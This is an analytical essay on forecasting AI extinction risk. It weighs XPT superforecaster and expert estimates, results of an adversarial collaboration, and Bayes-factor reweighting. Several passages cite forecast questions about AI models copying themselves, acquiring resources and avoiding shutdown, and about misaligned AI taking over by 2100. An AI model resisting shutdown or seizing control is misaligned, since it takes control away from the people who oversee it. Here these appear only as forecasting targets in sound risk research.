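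Skill may account for much less than 30% of the variation, because forecasters didn't have to answer all 38 questions and several of the questions were correlated. If skill accounts for 10%, a true correlation of 0.4 would appear as 0.13, and the XPT would fail to detect it more than half the time. Noise in the risk estimates, which is probably large, would weaken the observed correlation further.

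*Futures with Digital Minds* (2025), which surveyed experts about computer systems capable of subjective experience, found a similar result. It also asked the experts to predict their colleagues' answers, and those who did this well held much the same views as everyone else on most questions. They tended to expect faster growth in the number of digital minds once some existed, but with so many correlations, a few patterns will appear by chance. The accuracy score used only two questions, so it was even noisier than the XPT's. It also measured how well people predicted their colleagues' answers rather than events, a substitute the XPT also used when it rewarded people for guessing each other's long-run estimates.

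### Why a clear link would not settle the matter

Suppose the XPT had found a strong correlation, with the most accurate short-run forecasters putting the risk of human extinction from AI at 0.2% and the least accurate putting it at 3%. This would show what accurate short-run forecasters believe, but not that 0.2% is closer to the truth. That conclusion assumes that their skill carries over to forecasting extinction, and the correlation can't support the assumption because it includes no outcomes from 2100.

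A general tendency to expect little change could also explain the link, since it leads to both good short-run scores in a quiet period and low estimates of extinction risk.

The AI questions could create a correlation in the opposite direction. If people who expect fast AI progress also fear extinction more, they will look accurate after a few years of fast progress and inaccurate after a few years of slow progress, even though the danger by 2100 might be much the same either way. A single surprise affecting all the AI questions would determine the sign of the correlation, however many people took part.

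Agreement among the most accurate forecasters would be a more interesting sign than a difference in averages. If skill carried over well to long horizons, their long-run estimates should be closer together than other people's, because they would all be closer to the truth. But they might also agree because they had read the same arguments. Questions that resolve in 2030 will at least allow a test over a longer gap, by showing whether people who were accurate over two or three years were also accurate over eight.

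### Technology and politics

Long-run outcomes will also depend on politics, and people who have forecast AI's technical progress well may be bad at forecasting politics. Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, argues that successful AI forecasters mostly extended steady technical trends and took the results seriously even when they sounded like science fiction. Nobody can predict from such trends how voters will react to job losses or whether the United States and China will negotiate over AI.

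Nardo's main example is *What 2026 Looks Like*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, later the lead author of *AI 2027*, wrote in 2021. Kokotajlo correctly expected chatbots that write notes to themselves as they reason, AI agents, and training runs costing more than $100 million that companies could pay for out of revenue. He also expected a large surge in AI propaganda, an internet divided into separate ideological versions, and AI that changed people's political views, but has since said he was mostly wrong about these. The technical forecasts in *AI 2027* are also roughly on track, but in the scenario China brings its AI laboratories together by mid-2026, and in reality they still compete with each other.

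These examples come from one forecaster and his later team, and Nardo sorted the claims after the outcomes were known. But Tetlock and colleagues' results show a similar pattern. Specialists did better than generalists on nuclear weapons, where the engineering is well understood, but not on borders, which depend on politics.

If Nardo is right, the XPT's AI results should count for less in judging extinction estimates. This mostly weakens the case for the experts, whose advantage came from the AI questions.

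The political forecasts that failed all predicted dramatic changes that hadn't happened by 2026. Someone who expected little to change would have got them right, so the habit that made superforecasters too cautious about benchmarks might have helped them here. Nardo doubts that this will continue, because politics barely reacted to AI until mid-2026 but has now begun to.

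## From near-term results to extinction estimates

Nobody has measured how well skill at forecasting AI benchmarks carries over to forecasting extinction, and waiting for the extinction forecasts to resolve won't help much. The superforecasters' 0.38% and the experts' 3% both imply that AI will very probably not wipe out humanity by 2100. If it doesn't, that outcome had a 99.62% chance on the first figure and a 97% chance on the second, so the Bayes factor in the superforecasters' favour is:

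0.9962 / 0.97 ≈ 1.03

If extinction did not occur, someone who trusted both figures equally at the start would be 50.7% confident in the lower one by the end of the century. The evidence would favor the lower figure by a factor of 10 only after about 86 independent centuries without extinction.

Forecasts of catastrophe are slightly easier to test than forecasts of extinction because survivors could score them. The superforecasters gave catastrophe a 2% chance and the experts gave it 12%, so it would still take about 21 centuries without one to favour the lower figure by 10 to 1.

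As a substitute, the XPT rewarded people for predicting each other's long-run estimates. According to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk*, the fifth of superforecasters who did this best put the risk of extinction from any cause at 0.4%, and the fifth who did it worst put it at 7%. Among experts, the figures were 1.1% and 32%. One reading is that the people who best understood their opponents' arguments found the low estimates more convincing.

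But people often assume that others think as they do. If errors are measured in percentage points, someone who assumes this will be far off if her own estimate is 32% but only slightly off if it's 0.01%. Karger and colleagues found that strong proponents of AI risk did overestimate other people's long-range forecasts of it. So the pattern could appear even if the worried participants were right about extinction.

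### Asking forecasters for the link

Another approach is to ask forecasters which near-term events would change their extinction estimates, and by how much. The Forecasting Research Institute did this in April and May 2023 through an adversarial collaboration, a study in which opponents work together to find evidence that would change their minds. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) describes the results.

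Eleven of the 22 participants were sceptics who had put the chance of extinction from AI below 1% in the XPT. Nine of them were superforecasters. The other eleven, the "concerned" group, were AI safety researchers and generalists whom the organisers expected to put the chance above 10%. The organisers found them partly through staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the study. All 22 forecast whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years.

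Over eight weeks, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31. They debated online and in video calls, where each person had to summarise the other's views. Together with the organisers, they came up with about 250 ideas for near-term questions that might explain the disagreement. The organisers turned the most promising into forecasting questions, nearly all resolving by 2030. For each question, participants estimated the chance of a "yes" and the chance of catastrophe if the answer was "yes". The researchers then calculated the chance of catastrophe if it was "no". Most questions got about ten minutes of each person's time, and four got about an hour.

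The sceptics' median estimate rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates gave the policy response to AI as the reason.

Rosenberg and colleagues use two imaginary forecasters to show what an ideal question would do. Alice puts the risk at 1% and Bob at 40%, but they agree that it's 90% if AI causes explosive economic growth by 2030 and below 1% if it doesn't. They disagree only about the chance of that growth, which Alice puts at 1% and Bob at 44%. By 2030, they would know whether it had happened and would agree almost completely about the risk.

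One of the study's best questions was whether METR or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that AI models can copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. For a typical pair of opponents, the answer should narrow the gap by only about 5% on average, from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5.

Ten such questions wouldn't necessarily close half the gap. Their answers probably depend on each other, and the researchers didn't ask what participants would think if several events happened together.

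The sceptics' low estimates also limit how much they can expect to change their minds, so small expected changes are not a sign of stubbornness. Suppose a sceptic whose estimate is 0.1% thought there was a 20% chance of seeing evidence that would raise it to 1%. That possibility alone would require her current estimate to be at least 0.2%, twice what it is. To be consistent, she can give such evidence at most a 10% chance.

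A sceptic may still change her mind a lot if something she thought unlikely happens. The median sceptic gave the METR finding a 1% chance, but would raise her estimate of the risk tenfold, to 1%, if it happened. The concerned group gave the finding a 25% chance. If that is the right probability, the sceptics' median would rise on average to about 0.3%, roughly triple the original estimate but still far below 20%.

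### Why agreed predictions can't separate the camps

The XPT participants most and least worried about AI largely agreed on 45 shorter-run questions, according to readers' discussion of the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement. Morris, in a post written with the institute, points out that if both camps expect the same results in 2030, those results won't show which camp is right about 2100.

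If both camps give an event a 40% chance, the Bayes factor is 40/40 = 1 if it happens and 60/60 = 1 if it doesn't, so neither outcome is a reason to prefer one camp over the other. The factor is also 1 if both camps gave the event a 2% chance and it happens, but that result is a reason to trust both of them less.

Experts and superforecasters disagreed on the four AI questions discussed earlier. But the experts aren't the same group as the people worried about extinction, since some experts gave low estimates of the risk and some superforecasters gave high ones. The experts' better AI forecasts support the 3% figure only if what made them more accurate also shaped their extinction estimates. In the XPT, accuracy had a near-zero correlation with beliefs about risk, which gives no sign of such a link, although the test was weak.

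A useful question has to do two things. The camps must disagree about the answer, and the answer must matter to the long-run risk. These four questions from the adversarial collaboration show how hard it is to get both:

| Event by 2030 | Chance, concerned group | Chance, sceptics | Concerned group's risk estimate if yes / if no | Sceptics' risk estimate if yes / if no |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US government requires testing of AI before deployment | 80% | 10% | 21% / 21% | 0.10% / 0.10% |
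| METR or similar group finds the dangerous abilities | 25% | 1% | 25% / 23% | 1.0% / 0.10% |
| AI reaches a coding milestone | 65% | 70% | 25% / 16% | 0.12% / 0.12% |
| AI solves novel mathematics problems | 10% | 20% | 20% / 24% | 0.12% / 0.10% |

The question about testing would test the forecasters well, since a "yes" would favour the concerned group by 8 to 1 and a "no" would favour the sceptics by 4.5 to 1. But neither answer would change either group's median risk estimate. The coding question matters more to the concerned group's risk estimate, but it would do little to test the forecasters because the two groups gave it nearly the same probability.

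On the mathematics question, the sceptics expected more of AI than the concerned group did, so fast AI progress doesn't automatically vindicate the people who fear it most. If the proofs of 2026 meet the question's terms, they favour the sceptics' forecast by 2 to 1. Each group's forecast is the median of quick forecasts by 11 people, so the difference could be chance.

For each group, one of the most informative questions was whether people it already trusted would change their minds. The sceptics would put the risk at 1% if the median XPT superforecaster's estimate of AI extinction reached 5% by 2030. The concerned group would lower its estimate to 6% if at least three of five named AI safety researchers halved theirs. Updating in this way is reasonable, because respected people usually have reasons for changing their minds, but it doesn't identify what evidence would persuade those people.

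### Correcting the timeline and keeping the forecaster

The XPT's closing survey allows a more direct calculation. The superforecasters gave a median 0.225% chance of human extinction from AI by 2100, and 1% if advanced AI arrives by 2070. Their median probability that it would arrive by then was 13%. If these medians were one person's estimates, she would put the risk without advanced AI by 2070 at about 0.11%, since 0.13 × 1% + 0.87 × 0.11% is about 0.225%.

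Someone who thinks the superforecasters expected AI much too late can raise their 13% probability of advanced AI by 2070 and keep the rest of their judgment. A probability of 60% gives an extinction estimate of about 0.64%. Even if advanced AI by 2070 were certain, the estimate would be only 1%, a third of the experts' 3%. Slow timelines therefore explain only part of the superforecasters' low figure. An estimate above 1% requires doubting their beliefs about what would happen after advanced AI arrives, which the benchmark questions didn't test.

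### Reweighting the two estimates

The usual argument from the AI results is that they should shift trust from one group to the other. Suppose exactly one of the two extinction figures is right, and w is the probability that it's the experts'. Then:

estimate = w × 3% + (1 − w) × 0.38%

With equal weights, the estimate is 1.7%. The Bayes factor from the AI results is about 2.8, 5 or 65, depending on how much they reflect a common surprise. Updating the weights by these factors raises the estimate to 2.3%, 2.6% or 3.0%, respectively.

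This assumes that the factor of 5 from benchmark forecasts applies in full to extinction forecasts. If it applies only in part, one can raise it to a power between 0 and 1. A power of 1/2 reduces the factor to √5, or about 2.2, and gives an extinction estimate of 2.2%. If none of it applies, the power is 0, so the factor is 1 and the estimate stays at 1.7%.

The answer depends on how much someone trusted each group beforehand:

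| Starting weight on the experts' 3% | Before the AI results | Factor of 5, half carried over | Factor of 2.8 | Factor of 5 | Factor of 65 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.9% | 1.3% | 1.5% | 1.8% | 2.8% |
| 50% | 1.7% | 2.2% | 2.3% | 2.6% | 3.0% |
| 80% | 2.5% | 2.7% | 2.8% | 2.9% | 3.0% |

The results matter most to people who strongly favoured the superforecasters. For someone who initially gave the experts 20% of the weight, a factor of 5 doubles the estimate to 1.8%, slightly above the starting estimate of someone who weighted both groups equally. For someone who initially gave the experts 80%, the same factor raises the estimate by less than a fifth.

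Someone who began with equal weights can't double her initial estimate, because the ceiling is 3% and the experts' figure already accounted for almost nine-tenths of that estimate.

The method of averaging also matters. A geometric mean, which treats the gap between 0.1% and 1% as equal to the gap between 1% and 10%, gives 1.1% with equal weights and 2.1% when the weights shift by a factor of 5. It nearly doubles, while the ordinary average rises by about half. The ordinary average is correct if exactly one of the figures is right, but that assumption is hard to defend.

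### If neither group is right

Both groups underestimated AI progress, so a third hypothesis is that neither group's extinction figure deserves trust. Suppose someone gives each figure a 40% chance of being right and the third hypothesis a 20% chance. Suppose also that the AI results were five times as probable under the experts' view as under the superforecasters', and ten times as probable under the third hypothesis as under the superforecasters' view, because the third hypothesis implies faster progress than either group expected. If all of this evidence also applies to the extinction figures, the chances become about 9% for the superforecasters' figure, 45% for the experts' and 45% for neither.

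The overall estimate then depends mostly on how high the risk would be if neither group were right. If that risk is 10%, the estimate rises from 3.4% to 5.9%. If it is 0.1%, because AI turns out to be capable but easy to control, the estimate stays near 1.4%. The resolved questions can make this third hypothesis more plausible, but they don't show how high the risk would be if it were true.

The third hypothesis doesn't always gain weight either. If it were only the vague idea that nobody understands AI, it might have given the actual results no higher probability than the superforecasters did, and its weight would then fall from 20% to about 8%. A hypothesis gains weight from a surprising result only if it made that result likely, and "the forecasters were wrong" isn't specific enough to do that.

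### How much to discount the superforecasters

Some people would discount the XPT's superforecasters heavily because other strong forecasters gave much higher estimates. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum post *Tetlock on low AI xrisk* points to Samotsvety, which in September 2022 gave a 25% chance that misaligned AI would take over by 2100. Another commenter, on the XPT announcement, names Samotsvety, Metaculus and the forecaster Peter Wildeford as strong performers with higher estimates than the average superforecaster. If people with better records are more worried, the superforecasters' 0.38% estimate should count for much less.

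These examples are weaker than they look. An AI takeover could leave many people alive, so 25% and 0.38% are estimates of different outcomes. The reader who listed the three admits that it's a small sample, that they may share a community's views, and that he noticed them partly because he agrees with them. Samotsvety's forecast for MATH was also too cautious. *Is It So Much to Ask for a Nice Reliable Aggregated X-Risk Forecast?* (Dickens, 2025) reports that Metaculus gave only a 0.3% chance of human extinction from any cause by 2100 on its most active question about extinction. The XPT superforecasters' figure for any cause was 1%.

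The Forecasting Research Institute's position is closer to a small discount. Before any results came in, its *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* asked whether a group that proves right about AI in 2030 should also be trusted about 2100, and left the question open. In 2025, the institute still saw only limited evidence for such trust. Correlated questions and partial transfer both support this view, and together they give something like the rise from 1.7% to 2.2%.

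The institute based its conclusion on all 38 questions, though, and someone who cares only about AI could reasonably give more weight to the questions on which the experts did better. A discount that is small in percentage points can also be large in proportion. If someone began by giving the experts a weight of 20%, even half of a factor of 5 would raise their estimate by almost half, from 0.9% to 1.3%.

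*Tetlock on low AI xrisk* argues for no discount at all. In Tetlock's research, superforecasters predicted events better than domain experts did, so everyone should move towards their estimate. A reader of the adversarial collaboration's results adds that long, complicated arguments about the future are usually wrong, and that one that fails to persuade intelligent people chosen for their accuracy is probably not an exception. This reader also thinks the concerned group has more reason to be biased, because its members are among the most important people in history if they are right, while a superforecaster who moved from 0.1% to 2% would lose very little.

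This is a good reason to take the low estimates seriously. But giving the AI benchmark results no weight would make sense only if skill at forecasting benchmarks were completely unrelated to skill at forecasting extinction, and then it's hard to see why a record on elections and wars should count for so much. Another reader points out that predicting a break with history takes a longer argument than predicting more of the same, so length alone isn't a sign of bias. That explains why the arguments are long, but it doesn't make them more likely to be right.

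Others would trust all forecasters less. Dickens normally adopts Metaculus's predictions, but he finds no reliable group forecast of extinction and trusts his own estimates more. He gives AI a 50% chance of causing an existential catastrophe by 2100. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment from AI was 5%, but 10% when the question specified loss of human control as the cause. The second outcome is one way for the first to happen, so it can't be more likely. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), which reports the survey, acknowledges that the researchers aren't known to be skilled at forecasting in general and that question wording changed their answers.

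Question wording could affect extinction estimates more than any reweighting, since it drastically changed the public's answers. Superforecasters and experts are probably much less sensitive to wording, but if it changed their answers by even a factor of 3, that would be a larger effect than the factor of 5 has on someone who starts with equal weights.

Doubts about group forecasts apply to Dickens's own figure too. He calls his estimates "poorly-thought-out, weakly-endorsed", and they have no better record than the ones he rejects. Becoming less certain about a small risk also often raises the estimate, even without new evidence of danger. For example, someone who moves from 1% to an equal mix of 0.1%, 1% and 10% now has an average estimate of 3.7%, mostly because of the 10%.

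*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* recommends that planners use forecasts to decide which scenarios to prepare for, without relying on a precise probability. Military planners prepare for a war over Taiwan without first agreeing on how likely it is. One sceptic in the adversarial collaboration similarly thought that a 1% chance of AI killing 60% of humanity should get the same policy response as a 25% chance. This approach works for deciding whether to prepare at all, but it's less help in deciding how much to spend, since money for AI safety could also go towards preventing pandemics or nuclear war, and the case for each depends partly on how large the risks are.
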